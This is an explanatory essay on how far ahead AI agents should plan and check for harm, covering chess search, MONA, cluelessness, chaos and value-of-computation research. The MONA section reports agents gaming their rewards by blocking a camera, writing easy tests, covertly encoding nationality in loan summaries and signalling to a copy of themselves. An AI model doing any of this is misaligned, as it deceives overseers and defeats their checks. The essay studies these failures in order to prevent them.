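Hans Berliner, a computer scientist and former world champion of correspondence chess, described in the 1970s how this goes wrong and named it the horizon effect. Suppose a program will lose a bishop whatever it does, and the loss falls just within its search. It may find that giving away a pawn delays the capture until just after the search stops. The search then counts only the lost pawn, so the program gives up the pawn, and a few moves later it loses the bishop as well.

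Searching one move deeper only moves the cutoff, and the same problem can occur there. The usual remedy is quiescence search, which continues past the normal cutoff while the position is unsettled, for example because one piece can take another. Shannon proposed a similar rule in 1950, under which a program would keep searching while any piece was under attack from a less valuable piece, or had more attackers than defenders, up to a limit of about ten moves. Such a rule is a trigger in the sense Yudkowsky later had in mind, since the program uses a feature it can read off the board to decide whether to look further.

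Here is a simple position, with White to move:

| Side | King | Queen | Pawns |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | g1 | d1 | a2, b2, f2, g2, h2 |
| Black | g8 | e7 | d5, e6, f7, g7, h7 |

Each side has a queen and five pawns, worth 14 points. White's queen can take the pawn on d5, which makes the count 14 to 13. A program that looks only one move ahead scores this as winning a pawn. But the pawn on e6 can then take the queen, which makes the count 5 to 13 and leaves White 8 points behind.

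With quiescence search, the program keeps searching after the queen takes the pawn, because Black can make a capture. Black has 24 legal replies, but the program examines only the one capture, in which a pawn takes the queen. It finds that White then has nothing to capture, and stops with a score of −8. A quiet move such as h2 to h3 leaves the score at 0 and allows Black no captures, so the program prefers it and keeps its queen.

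The trigger works well here because a pending capture makes a count of the pieces misleading. The closed rules also help, since nothing off the board can affect the game and a programmer can list all the violent moves (captures, checks and pawn promotions) in advance. A programmer can also test a rule quickly and harmlessly by playing thousands of games overnight with and without it, then keeping the version that wins more often.

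An agent moving refrigerators has none of these advantages. Nobody has a complete list of the dangerous things it might do, weight is only loosely related to harm, and nobody can test the rule by repeatedly dropping refrigerators near people.

Even in chess, the trigger misses some dangers. A bishop that takes a pawn on h2 may be trapped by a pawn on g3, and White's king then walks over and captures it. The king's first moves capture nothing, so a quiescence search that follows only captures will stop too early and count the bishop as safe.

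### Short horizons as a safety measure

Some researchers have proposed making agents short-sighted on purpose. Holtman describes an agent that runs indefinitely but always plans as if the world will end in N steps. After each action it plans N steps ahead again, so the imagined end is always N steps away.

Holtman expects three benefits. The agent will never start a project that pays off only after more than N steps, such as building up new abilities over a long period, which makes its actions easier to interpret. A mistake in its goals about the far future will have no immediate effect on safety. And if people had to fight the agent, they could exploit its failure to plan further ahead.

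These are arguments about a mathematical design, and Holtman reports no experiments testing them. They are convincing for schemes that benefit the agent only after N steps, but the agent will still do harmful things that benefit it sooner. Choosing N may also be difficult, because an agent must plan more than an hour ahead to do much gardening, but a year is long enough for quite elaborate schemes.

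### MONA

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to make an agent short-sighted but still useful. They studied reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding it for what it does. Such agents sometimes learn reward hacking, or getting a high reward in a way their designers would not want. Hacks that take several steps are particularly hard to detect because each step may look harmless.

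MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The training makes the agent maximise only the reward for its next action, and that reward has two parts:

reward = immediate result + overseer's approval

The overseer, which can be a person or another AI system, must estimate how useful the action will be later, without waiting to see what happens. The agent can therefore learn to take a step that helps only in the long run, provided the overseer understands why it helps.

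Farquhar and colleagues proved that an agent trained this way has an incentive to influence its current situation, its immediate reward and the overseer's approval of the current action. It has no incentive to influence later situations or rewards, whereas an ordinary agent has an incentive to influence all of them. The proof covers only what the training rewards, so an agent might still pursue long-term schemes for other reasons, such as habits from earlier training.

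In one of their experiments, an agent on a small grid has to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera pointed at the hole ends the episode when it records a box going in. Each box adds 1 point and each step subtracts 0.01. Pushing one box in as intended scores 0.94 if it takes 6 steps. If the agent first blocks the camera's view with a box, it can push both boxes into the hole, which scores 1.75 even if it takes 25 steps.

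In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) reanalysed the published data from this experiment. After ordinary training, the agent cheated 91.5 percent of the time and did the task as intended 7.7 percent of the time. With MONA, it cheated 0 percent of the time and did the task as intended 99.9 percent of the time. Farquhar and colleagues also tried intermediate horizons, and cheating became more likely as the agent optimised over more steps.

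The other two experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older language model. In one, the model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself, and its reward depended on whether the program passed those tests. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but very easy to pass, so its rewards rose while its programs did badly on proper tests. It earned lower rewards with MONA but wrote better programs.

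In the other experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's finances did so only 70 percent of the time. The ordinary model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary. For example, it described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and those of an otherwise identical English applicant with suspicion. With MONA, the model's decisions did not depend on nationality, and it did about as well as possible without that information.

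The protection depends on the overseer not using real outcomes. In a variation on the loan experiment, a frozen copy of the model made the decision using each summary, and the score for that decision determined the summary's approval. The model soon learned to signal the nationality to the copy, and the cheating returned.

A practical system would need an overseer that can judge many actions, and building one may be difficult. Heath replaced the perfect overseer in the box experiment with one that had learned from examples. The best version never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. Heath attributes the low success rate to too little training, which lasted at most 3,072 steps compared with about a million in the original. If so, the absence of cheating is weak evidence that the learned overseer prevents it, because an agent that has barely learned the task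 has probably not learned to cheat either.

MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step, such as writing a program that simply contains the expected answers to the tests. The agent also still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action, and it will probably never learn a good strategy that the overseer doesn't understand. In 2016 AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would probably have marked it down. Because of this drawback, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They meant it for much more capable ones.

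### Planning ahead and checking ahead

A short horizon can make an agent safer by limiting what it tries to achieve, but it can also make the agent more dangerous by limiting which consequences it checks for. For example, suppose a gardening agent must keep a lawn free of weeds and plans seven days ahead. It has no reason to spend a year gaining control of the neighbours' gardens to stop their weeds from spreading, because that would bring no benefit this week. But it will also use a weed killer that poisons the village well three months later, because it doesn't check that far ahead.

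A designer can avoid this by using two horizons. The agent chooses the plan with the best predicted results over the next N steps, but only from plans whose predicted harm over a much longer period of M steps is acceptable. For the gardening agent, N might be a week and M ten years. MONA has a similar structure, because the agent looks one step ahead while the overseer considers the longer term. Yudkowsky's predictive horizon is about how far ahead to check for harm, so the arguments for short-sighted agents don't justify shortening it.

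The long check can only reject plans, and this probably matters. If the designer instead subtracted all the harm predicted over ten years from the agent's score, the agent would have a reason to plan ten years ahead. It might then decide to take over the neighbours' gardens after all, to stop them using weed killer. When the check can only reject plans, the agent has less to gain from such schemes, though it may still look for plans whose harm the check fails to predict.

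Model error is a weaker objection to checking far ahead than to planning far ahead. A planner compares many sequences and picks the one with the highest predicted score, so it tends to pick sequences that its model overrates. A check examines only one finished plan. Its ten-year prediction may still be poor and will cause both misses and false alarms, but a check that stops after seven days misses every harm that takes longer than a week to appear.

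Long checks take a lot of computation, so the agent still needs a trigger for deciding which plans require one. In chess, searching one move further was enough to reveal the lost queen, but the gardening agent could simulate its plan for an eighth day, or a thirtieth, and still find nothing wrong. The trigger would have to respond to something the agent can observe on the day it sprays, such as a statement on the label that the chemical does not break down in soil.

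## Do the effects of an action fade, cancel out or grow?

A discount factor lets an agent ignore the far future by giving it less weight. A better reason would be that actions make no difference there. Suppose the effects of every action halved each year. After ten years, less than a thousandth of the total effect would remain, and an agent could stop checking at that point, however much its designers cared about later generations.

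### Ripples on a pond

In the chapter *Ethics in Relation to Conduct* of *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out that the choice between two actions may change the universe for all time, but nobody can forecast the effects more than a few centuries ahead. People usually think they have acted rationally if they have secured a balance of good over a few years, months or days. They are right only if later effects will probably not reverse that balance, an assumption Moore called a "large postulate".

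Moore suggested that an action at first makes a prominent change in a small area, and later only trifling changes over a wide one, because events depend more and more on circumstances that the action did not affect. He reasoned that most great goods and evils are prominent changes, so the trifling ones should rarely outweigh them. He admitted that this needed proof, and that without a proof nobody has rational grounds for calling one action even probably better than another.

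J. J. C. Smart was less cautious seventy years later, writing that remote consequences approach zero "like the furthermost ripples on a pond". The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves quotes the passage in *Cluelessness* (2016).

Some effects fade. If someone airs a heated room for five minutes, the thermostat soon brings it back to its old temperature. But releasing a pair of rabbits on an island with plenty of grass and no foxes will have more effect after ten years than after one.

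### Small acts and future people

Consequentialism is the view that the rightness of an action depends only on how good its consequences are. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman argued that this view cannot guide us because we know almost nothing about the long-term consequences of what we do. Many important actions, such as killing someone or having a child, change who will exist later, and those people's lives have consequences of their own.

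Greaves argues that trivial actions do this too. If you stop to help an old woman across the road, you slightly change the timing of both your journeys, and you each delay or hurry other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds are almost certain to change which sperm fertilises the egg. A different child is then born, who will act differently throughout its life. If that child and all its descendants have two children each, the tenth generation will contain 1,024 people who would not otherwise have existed.

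Greaves uses the theory of random walks to argue that an action's good and bad effects are unlikely to cancel out. Suppose an action has n unforeseen effects, each equally likely to add or subtract 1 point, independently of the others. The average distance of their total from zero is about 0.8 × √n. With 10,000 effects, that is about 80 points, and the chance of an exact balance is only 0.8 percent. If helping the old woman is worth 1 point, the unforeseen effects will make the result worse overall about 49.6 percent of the time.

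The effects therefore don't reliably fade, and they don't reliably cancel. The remaining hope for a checker would be to predict them.

### How chaos limits prediction

In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially. If two copies of the system start a distance E₀ apart, then after time t the distance is roughly

E(t) = E₀ × e^(kt)

where k is the growth rate. If a forecast is useful until its error reaches some size M, it lasts for a time

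T = (1/k) × ln(M / E₀)

so the horizon rises only with the logarithm of the precision. Angelidis, Makris and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Can We Trust Chaos?*, discuss a simple example called the logistic map, which repeatedly replaces a number x with 4x(1 − x). Here are two runs that start almost together:

| Steps | Starting from 0.200 | Starting from 0.201 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.201 | 0.001 |
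| 3 | 0.289 | 0.298 | 0.009 |
| 6 | 0.971 | 0.992 | 0.021 |
| 9 | 0.962 | 0.449 | 0.513 |

The difference doubles at each step on average, and after nine steps the first run can't be used to predict the second. Each extra decimal digit of precision extends the prediction horizon by about 3.3 steps.

Weather forecasts have the same difficulty. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) reports that errors in several AI weather models double about every 33 to 37 hours. With a doubling time of 35 hours, measuring today's weather a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by about ten doublings, or 14.5 days. Another thousandfold improvement would add only another 14.5 days. Forecasting a year further ahead would require measurement errors about 10^75 times smaller.

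The real atmosphere may be less predictable than this, because small things such as clouds change much faster than large ones such as storm systems, so small errors grow faster than large ones. Brisch and Kantz (2019), in *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems*, reanalysed published results from an American weather model and found this pattern. If errors are measured as a fraction of their largest possible size, their fitted formula gives a horizon of

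T = (1 − E₀^0.63) / 0.063 days

Even as E₀ approaches zero, T never exceeds 15.9 days. Better measurements soon stop helping:

| Improvement in the initial error | Days gained if errors double every 35 hours | Days gained under Brisch and Kantz's formula |
|---|---|---|
| From 0.1 to 0.01 | 4.8 | 2.8 |
| From 0.01 to 0.001 | 4.8 | 0.7 |
| From 0.001 to 0.0001 | 4.8 | 0.2 |

Researchers still disagree about how far ahead weather can be predicted. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) adjusted the starting conditions of GraphCast, an AI weather model, until its forecasts matched the weather of 2020 as closely as possible. The adjusted forecasts had some skill up to 33 days ahead. But the method used the weather that followed, and nobody knows whether a forecaster could find such starting conditions in advance.

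AI weather models may also be misleading about small disturbances, even when their forecasts are good. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of Pangu-Weather. The version that advances 24 hours at a time gave skilful forecasts for 9.3 days, but tiny disturbances grew far too slowly in it. They grew much more realistically in the version that advances one hour at a time, but its forecasts were skilful for only 2 days. The paper attributes this to training data that leave out small, fast processes. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) tested four newer models and found that they also reproduced the rapid early growth of very small errors poorly.

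Chaos limits how far ahead an agent can predict, but the limit depends on what is being predicted. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Oslo on a particular day next January, but January will almost certainly be colder than July. The gardening agent's weed killer took three months to reach the village well, far beyond the range of any weather forecast, yet a chemist could have predicted it.

### Actual and foreseeable effects

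An action's actual effects are everything that happens because of it. Its foreseeable effects are those the agent has some reason to think more likely if it acts than if it doesn't. Greaves counts even very unlikely effects as foreseeable, as long as the action changes their probability in a definite direction. An injured pedestrian is a foreseeable effect of dropping a refrigerator from a window, even if there is only a 1 percent chance that someone is below.

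This distinction is the basis of Greaves's reply to Lenman. She accepts that nobody can be much more than 50 percent confident that one action will turn out better than another over all time. But an agent can still compare their expected values. Suppose helping the old woman is worth 1 point, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a murderous dictator, whose rule would be worth −1,000,000 points, comes to power in the next century. Helping her could bring this about, but so could walking past her, and the agent has no reason to think either more likely. Helping has an expected value of 1 − 1,000 = −999 points, and walking past has −1,000. Helping is better by 1 point, however terrible the dictator would be.

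Lenman objects that this relies on the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give possibilities equal probabilities when we have no more reason to believe one than another. The principle contradicts itself if it is applied without restriction. For example, when you know only that someone is about to take a book from a shelf, the probability that the book is red seems to be a half if the options are "red" and "not red", but a tenth if the options are ten colours including red.

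Greaves replies that this refutes only the unrestricted principle. People sensibly give a coin equal chances of heads and tails, and medical statistics often starts from similar assumptions. Elinor Mason had argued in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) that we can't defend the principle independently but can't reason practically without it. Greaves's answer seems convincing for the old woman, because for every story in which helping her leads to a dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which walking past her does.

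This removes most of the problem for a machine, which doesn't need to trace how a few seconds' delay affects who is born in the next century. It still has to find effects that it could foresee but hasn't yet, such as the bomb coming along on R1's wagon. A trigger for looking further is useful only if it picks out actions that have such effects.

### When the reasons point both ways

Greaves thinks the indifference argument fails in what she calls complex cases, where we have specific reasons to expect both good and bad long-term effects and no clear way to weigh them. Her main example is a charity that gives out bednets to prevent malaria. Evaluators count the young children whose lives the nets save. But saving children also affects the size of the population, and foreign funding might weaken the pressure on governments to provide health care. These indirect effects could be larger than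 the direct benefit, and nobody knows whether they are good or bad overall. The arguments on the two sides are of different kinds, so they can't be matched one for one like the stories about the dictator.

A deep check could end the same way. Suppose the gardening agent considers releasing a beetle that eats weeds. The benefit is 10 points, but if the beetle spreads to nearby farms, the loss is 100. Some evidence suggests a 1 percent chance of this, and other evidence suggests 20 percent. The expected value is 9 on the first estimate and −10 on the second, compared with 0 for doing nothing.

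Greaves considers several rules for an agent that has a range of probabilities. A liberal rule forbids an action only if some alternative is better on every estimate, so it permits both releasing the beetle and doing nothing. A restrictive rule forbids an action if some alternative is better on any estimate, so it forbids both. Greaves tentatively prefers a third rule, under which it is indeterminate what the agent may do. This rule may describe how people feel about such choices, but a machine could not use it to choose an action. A designer who wants the agent to hold back would have to add a preference for doing nothing or for asking a person.

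Yim argues in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* that Greaves's distinction between the two kinds of case fails, and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes. J. M. Burch-Brown is more hopeful in *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014), arguing on statistical grounds that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences even though we don't know the distant ones. This argument helps an agent with a long record of similar actions, which an agent about to release a new kind of beetle doesn't have.

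### Savage's small worlds

The statistician Leonard Savage (1972) faced the same difficulty while building a general theory of rational choice in *Foundations of Statistics*. In his best-known example, you have broken five good eggs into a bowl and have a sixth that may be rotten. You can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. Using the saucer adds some washing-up but saves the other five eggs if the sixth is rotten.

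That gives three actions, two possible states of the egg and six outcomes. If you aren't sure whether one bad egg spoils an omelet, you can double the number of states. You can also plan what to do about breakfast if the omelet is ruined. Savage summed up this approach with the proverb "Look before you leap". Taken to its extreme, it would require you to choose a policy for the rest of your life, covering everything that might happen. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" because no human being could do it, and added that we can't even plan a picnic that way.

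Savage proposed applying the theory only within a "small world", a simplified problem that leaves out nearly everything. The omelet table, for example, leaves out whether the washing-up might make someone late for work. But he wrote that he was "unable to formulate criteria for selecting these small worlds". He thought the choice might always depend on judgment and experience, though he noted that people agree about it fairly well in practice.

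Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, complains that Savage's followers have ignored this restriction and treat the theory as the rational way to make every decision. A trigger could supply only part of the rule that Savage lacked, by signalling that an agent's current small world may be too small. The refrigerator's weight, for example, is a reason to add the pavement to the model.

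### Measuring impact by the agent's own beliefs

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher in AI safety, proposed an impact measure that counts only what the agent can foresee. The setup in *The mathematics of reduced impact* has one AI write the program for a second AI, which will make paperclips. The program travels along a wire, where a random event may erase it. The first AI predicts what the world will be like if the program arrives and if it doesn't, and the difference is a penalty:

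penalty = Σ |P(W | program arrives) − P(W | program erased)|

No two detailed predictions would match, so each W is a group of similar worlds. Armstrong suggests grouping worlds by a huge number of measurements, from each country's GDP to the price of circus tickets.

Penalizing an AI for every actual difference it makes would be useless, because everything makes a difference. Armstrong notes that a different species of plant in a back garden would change the positions of atoms in the sun within eight minutes. This is also a problem for impact measures based on particles. The proposed penalty avoids it by separately estimating the probability of an outcome with and without the AI's activity, then subtracting. Suppose a hurricane will hit one of 100 towns, and the AI's activity will probably change which one. If the AI has no idea how, each town has a 1 percent chance either way, and the penalty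 is zero.

Yudkowsky objected in the comments that an AI with such a penalty might use enormous power to cancel out its own butterfly effects. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that the AI would not expect to have any such effects. He compared a hurricane to the combined result of a million random events. If a hurricane formed whenever an odd number of a million coins landed heads, turning over one coin would always change the outcome, but if you couldn't see the others, the chance would be 50 percent before and after. Even if there were only 20 other coins and you were 90 percent sure of each, turning yours over would move the chance only from 49.4 to 50.6 percent.

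Christiano seems right about chaotic effects, but other side effects are easier to predict. A commenter called wedrifid imagined an AI that knows its answer to a mathematical question will lead to new physics and then to a new source of energy. The AI foresees a huge impact from a single "yes" and may take drastic action to prevent it. In Yudkowsky's version, the AI's answer causes a researcher to break up with a partner, and the AI then goes to extreme lengths to reunite them. Christiano proposed counting only effects outside the AI's sealed box during the next hour, and he doubted that a more generally useful version was possible.

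Another objection is that harm to unknown victims is still harm. Suppose a warehouse robot lets one poisoned bottle into a shipment of a million. Each customer's risk rises by only one in a million, so if the AI measures each customer separately and ignores tiny changes, it will detect no impact. If it measured the total number of poisonings, it would detect a rise from 0 to 1. The result therefore depends on which measurements the designer chose. The hurricane is a harder case, because no choice of measurements would reveal a victim in advance. A zero penalty may be reasonable there, since the AI can't predict which town needs protection, but people in the second town still die.

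The measure also doesn't penalise an agent for effects it fails to foresee. Dennett's R1 didn't realise that the bomb would come out with the wagon, so by its own beliefs pulling the wagon had almost no impact beyond moving the battery. A designer could have a better-informed model calculate the penalty, but that model would still have to predict the world twice, once with the action and once without. Armstrong's measure is therefore a kind of deep check and can't replace a trigger.

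## When is a deep check worth its cost, and how good must the trigger be?

Armstrong's impact measure needs two predictions of the world for every action it scores, and few actions justify that much work. Whether one does depends on how much work the thinking takes and how much it might improve the decision. Statisticians and computer scientists have studied this tradeoff since the 1950s.

### The price of thinking

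Under ordinary decision theory, an agent should take the action with the highest expected value, regardless of how long that action takes to find. The statistician I. J. Good used the term "type II rationality" for choosing well when the time and effort of deciding also count. *Finding the Time to Think* (2026) traces the idea to a 1952 paper by Good.

*Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 2013), a 1987 paper that went online much later, examines the value of computation in software that helps doctors with diagnosis. It splits that value into what the doctor gains by knowing more about the patient and what the doctor loses by waiting. If waiting does enough harm, a rough method has a higher expected value than a complete analysis.

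Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989), treated each step of a search as a decision in its own right. In their framework, which *Rational Deployment of CSP Heuristics* (2011) sets out formally, an agent has a list of ordinary actions and a list of computations, and can run some of the computations before it acts. The value of a computation is

E[score of the action chosen after computing] − E[score of the action the agent would choose now] − cost

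where E means the expected value. If the result can't change what the agent does, the first two terms are equal and the computation is a waste, however interesting the result.

The removal robot scores 10 for dropping the refrigerator out of the window, but loses 10,000 if this injures someone. It scores 8 for carrying the refrigerator downstairs. Suppose that looking at the pavement takes 0.5 off the score and always reveals whether anyone is there. A robot that looks will drop the refrigerator if the pavement is clear and carry it if not.

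| Chance that someone is below | Best choice without looking | Expected score without looking | Expected score with looking, before its cost | Value of looking, after its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | Drop | 9.90 | 10.00 | −0.40 |
| 1 in 10,000 | Drop | 9.00 | 10.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 in 100 | Carry | 8.00 | 9.98 | 1.48 |
| 9 in 10 | Carry | 8.00 | 8.20 | −0.30 |

Looking is most valuable when the chance is 1 in 5,000, where the robot has no preference between dropping the refrigerator and carrying it. At 1 in 100, looking is still worthwhile because it usually lets the robot use the quicker route. It doesn't prevent any injuries, since a robot that didn't look would carry the refrigerator. At 9 in 10, looking is pointless because the robot will almost certainly take the stairs anyway.

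### Deciding how long to think

Working out that table takes more effort than glancing at a pavement. The robot could first consider whether the table is worth working out, but that takes computation too, and so does deciding whether to consider it. This regress of deliberation can end only when the agent takes a step without assessing whether it is worthwhile, so a designer should do the difficult thinking beforehand and make sure that step needs little computation. A trigger that runs on every action is such a step.

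Labiosa and Hanna (2026), in *When to Plan*, built an agent on this principle. It can react instantly, using neural networks trained to imitate a planner, or take time to run the planner itself. A controller learned by trial and error when to plan, using only inputs that can be computed without any search. One of the most important inputs is disagreement among the agent's four reactive networks. If they output different actions, the agent is probably in an unfamiliar situation.

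They tested the agent on five simulated tasks, counting the time it spent on planning and acting. It took 24.3 units of time on average to push boxes onto targets, compared with 44.7 for the best fixed strategy and 133.0 for always reacting. It beat every fixed strategy on the other four tasks too. Without the disagreement signal, its average time over the five tasks rose from 24.1 to 36.8.

The planner had a perfect model of each task, which real agents lack. The controller learned when to plan but not how far ahead. As planning required more computation, it planned less often, but the mix of short and long plans stayed about the same.

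Disagreement among networks is evidence that a quick reaction may be wrong, but it is a poor guide to how much harm a mistake would do. If four networks had all learned the same dangerous action, such as dropping a refrigerator out of a window, they would agree on it.

### Computations that pay only in combination

The easiest way to value a computation is to assume the agent will act immediately after it. Russell and Wefald called this the single-step assumption and used it in an Othello program that always ran the search step with the highest estimated value. The program soundly beat a standard search method while examining significantly fewer positions. However, Russell and Wefald also showed that the assumption is "untenable in general".

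For example, suppose there is a balcony between the window and the pavement, and each has a 50 percent chance of having someone on it. If the robot looks only at the pavement and finds it clear, it will still carry the refrigerator, because someone may be on the balcony. Looking only at the balcony doesn't help either, because someone may be on the pavement. But both are clear a quarter of the time, and a robot that has looked at both can then score 10 instead of 8, which adds 0.5 on average. If each look lowers the score by 0.1 and the robot skips the second when the first reveals someone, looking lowers the score by 0.15 on average, so the net gain is 0.35. A robot that considers the value of only one look at a time will miss this gain because it will never take the first look.

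*Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) credits Hay, Russell, Tolpin and Shimony (2012), among others, with emphasising this difference between a computation's immediate value and the value of later computations it makes possible. Designers of medical software had already met the same problem when choosing tests for patients. *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton, 2013; first presented in 1991) explains that comparing every possible sequence of tests is intractable, so designers usually assumed that the doctor would order only one more. It instead uses the statistical properties of large samples to estimate the combined value of many tests.

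*Learning to select computations* (2017) uses a lower and an upper limit instead. Before costs are subtracted, starting to compute is worth at least what the agent would gain by acting after one step of computation, and at most what it would gain from perfect information. For the robot's first look, those limits are 0 and 0.5. Knowing them makes it much easier for an agent to learn a good rule for choosing computations.

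An agent can often spot a harmful side effect only by combining facts. R1's bomb was on the wagon, and whatever is on a wagon moves with it, but neither fact alone is a reason to leave the wagon where it is. The agent should therefore use a trigger to decide whether a whole deep check is worth running. If it stops as soon as one step reveals nothing, it will miss such harms.

### Language models that learn when to plan

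Many agents built on language models write out their reasoning before every action. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, tested whether this is worthwhile in Crafter, a survival game inspired by Minecraft. They held that an agent should plan only when the expected improvement exceeds the cost, and they counted the instability caused by constantly changing plans as part of that cost. Tokens, the word fragments that a model writes, measure how much computation each agent used:

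| Llama model | Training for the game | When it plans | Score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | None | Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| 70B | None | Every 4 steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| 70B | None | Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |
| 8B | Reinforcement learning | Never | 0.274 | 505 |
| 8B | Reinforcement learning | When it chooses | 0.210 | 10,819 |
| 8B | Examples, then reinforcement learning | Never | 0.298 | 878 |
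| 8B | Examples, then reinforcement learning | When it chooses | 0.387 | 1,714 |

The large model did worse when it planned at every step than when it planned at every fourth step, and used more than three times as many tokens. The small model, with roughly a ninth as many parameters, slightly outscored it after learning when to plan. But the small model first needed examples of runs that mixed planning with acting directly. Without them, it did worse when it chose when to plan than when it never planned.

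Models told to plan "only when necessary" tended to plan always or never. In early experiments, agents penalized for excessive planning often stopped planning altogether. Penalizing an agent for each deep check could have the same effect.

*Efficient Agents* (2025) also found that planning more often can reduce accuracy. On GAIA, a set of difficult questions that require web searches and other tools, an agent that revised its plan every second step answered 57.58 percent correctly, compared with 53.33 percent when it revised at every step or every fourth step. Generating four possible actions at each step and keeping the best used a third more tokens than generating one, and raised accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points.

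Later methods have saved a lot of computation. *ARES* (2026) trains a separate model to set how hard an agent thinks at each step. The agent uses up to 52.7 percent fewer reasoning tokens than it would if it thought hard at every step, and it succeeds almost as often. *AdaptR1* (2026) teaches a model to skip reasoning at some steps of a multi-part question, which cut reasoning tokens by 69.71 percent without making the answers worse.

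Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Think?*, look for unnecessary reasoning in successful runs. They delete one piece of reasoning and measure whether the model becomes less likely to take the same actions from that point on. If it doesn't, they treat the reasoning as removable and train the model to do without it. This reduced reasoning tokens by 32.3 to 80.2 percent on four benchmarks, with comparable success.

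This method roughly measures the value of a computation afterward, and applying it to safety checks would be risky. If 999 of 1,000 deep checks confirm the agent's plan, deleting any of those 999 would leave its actions unchanged. The method would mark them all as unnecessary, and the model might learn to also skip the one that would not have confirmed the plan.

An agent can also learn how far to simulate. In *Imagine-then-Plan*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to choose how many steps to imagine before each action, with a small penalty for each imagined step. It succeeded on 88.57 percent of simulated household tasks, but on 71.42 percent without the final stage of training, in which it practised choosing actions and how far to imagine by trial and error.

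Models without such training can be poor judges of when to simulate. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let nine models, now old, choose when to use a simulator. Some used it less than 1 percent of the time. Models misused about 15 percent of the predictions, and having the simulator sometimes made their results worse, by up to 5 percent. In the tasks that required actions, the simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so poor simulation can't explain the problems there.

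An agent that chooses well what to work on can also end up thinking more. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) made this choice an explicit part of an agent. Across four benchmarks and three frontier models, the agent outperformed agents without this addition in every matched comparison at the main budget settings, and it used more of its computing allowance than they did.

These experiments reward models for completing tasks, so they provide little evidence about rare and severe harms. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) cites a finding by Fan and colleagues that when reasoning models divide a shared token budget between questions, they respond only weakly to how many points each question is worth. Such models may not check more carefully when more is at stake, so a designer would do better to make the trigger depend on the stakes.

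### The trigger rule

Suppose an agent has a finished plan and will carry it out unless a deep check finds something wrong. Let p be the chance that the plan is harmful, given the cheap signals, and L the loss if it is. The deep check costs c and catches a harmful plan with probability d. Without the check, the expected loss is pL. With it, the expected loss is p(1 − d)L, plus the cost c. The check is therefore worth running when

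p × L × d > c

Suppose phoning a customer about a payment costs a bank $5 and, if the payment is fraudulent, stops the fraud 80 percent of the time. If a $1,500 payment has a 2 percent chance of being fraudulent, the call saves 0.02 × $1,500 × 0.8 = $24 on average, so the bank should phone. For a $40 payment with the same chance of fraud, the call saves only 64 cents on average. The bank will miss some $40 frauds if it doesn't phone, but preventing them would cost more than it saved.

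Dividing both sides by L × d gives the threshold c/(Ld), and the bank should call when p is above it. For a $1,500 payment, the threshold is about 0.4 percent. A cheap signal helps only if it can move p across the threshold. Suppose payments made at night are fraudulent 3 percent of the time and those made by day 2 percent. The time of day is then evidence of fraud, but the bank should phone about a $1,500 payment either way, because both rates are above 0.4 percent.

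The survey *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) describes agents that follow a rough version of this rule. They run low-risk actions, such as looking something up, with little deliberation. Before actions that are hard to undo, such as payments, they do extra checks or ask a human to confirm.

The rule compares checking a plan with carrying it out unchecked, but abandoning the plan is sometimes better than either. If there is a 9 in 10 chance that someone is under the window, p × L × d is 9,000, far above the c of 0.5, but the robot should skip the check and use the stairs. The cost c should also include the losses from harmless plans that the check blocks by mistake. If one honest customer in 20 doesn't answer the phone, and the bank loses $20 of profit when it refuses the payment, these refusals add about $1 to the cost of each call, bringing it to about $6.

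It is easy to overestimate d. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond State Consistency*, studied a language model that simulates WebShop, a text-based online shop for testing agents. The simulator predicted the next page exactly 79 percent of the time. The researchers had agents work in the simulator, then replayed their actions in the actual shop. The replayed actions of an agent based on Qwen3-8B, a small model, succeeded on only 34.5 percent of the tasks that the agent could do directly in the shop. For GPT-4o, the figure was 76 percent.

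One reason is that a prediction can reproduce almost an entire page but omit the one product the agent needs. Training the simulator to preserve whatever affects the agent's next action raised the small model's figure to 48.3 percent. The study measured success at shopping, not the detection of harm, but a simulation could omit a pedestrian in the same way.

### When the loss is enormous and nobody knows the probability

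If L is 10^12 and the deep check costs 20 and always works, it is worth running whenever p is above 1 in 50 billion. No one can reliably estimate probabilities that small for a new kind of action. Even if n similar actions have all been harmless, we can be 95 percent confident only that p is below about 3/n. Showing with that confidence that p is below the threshold would take about 150 billion harmless actions.

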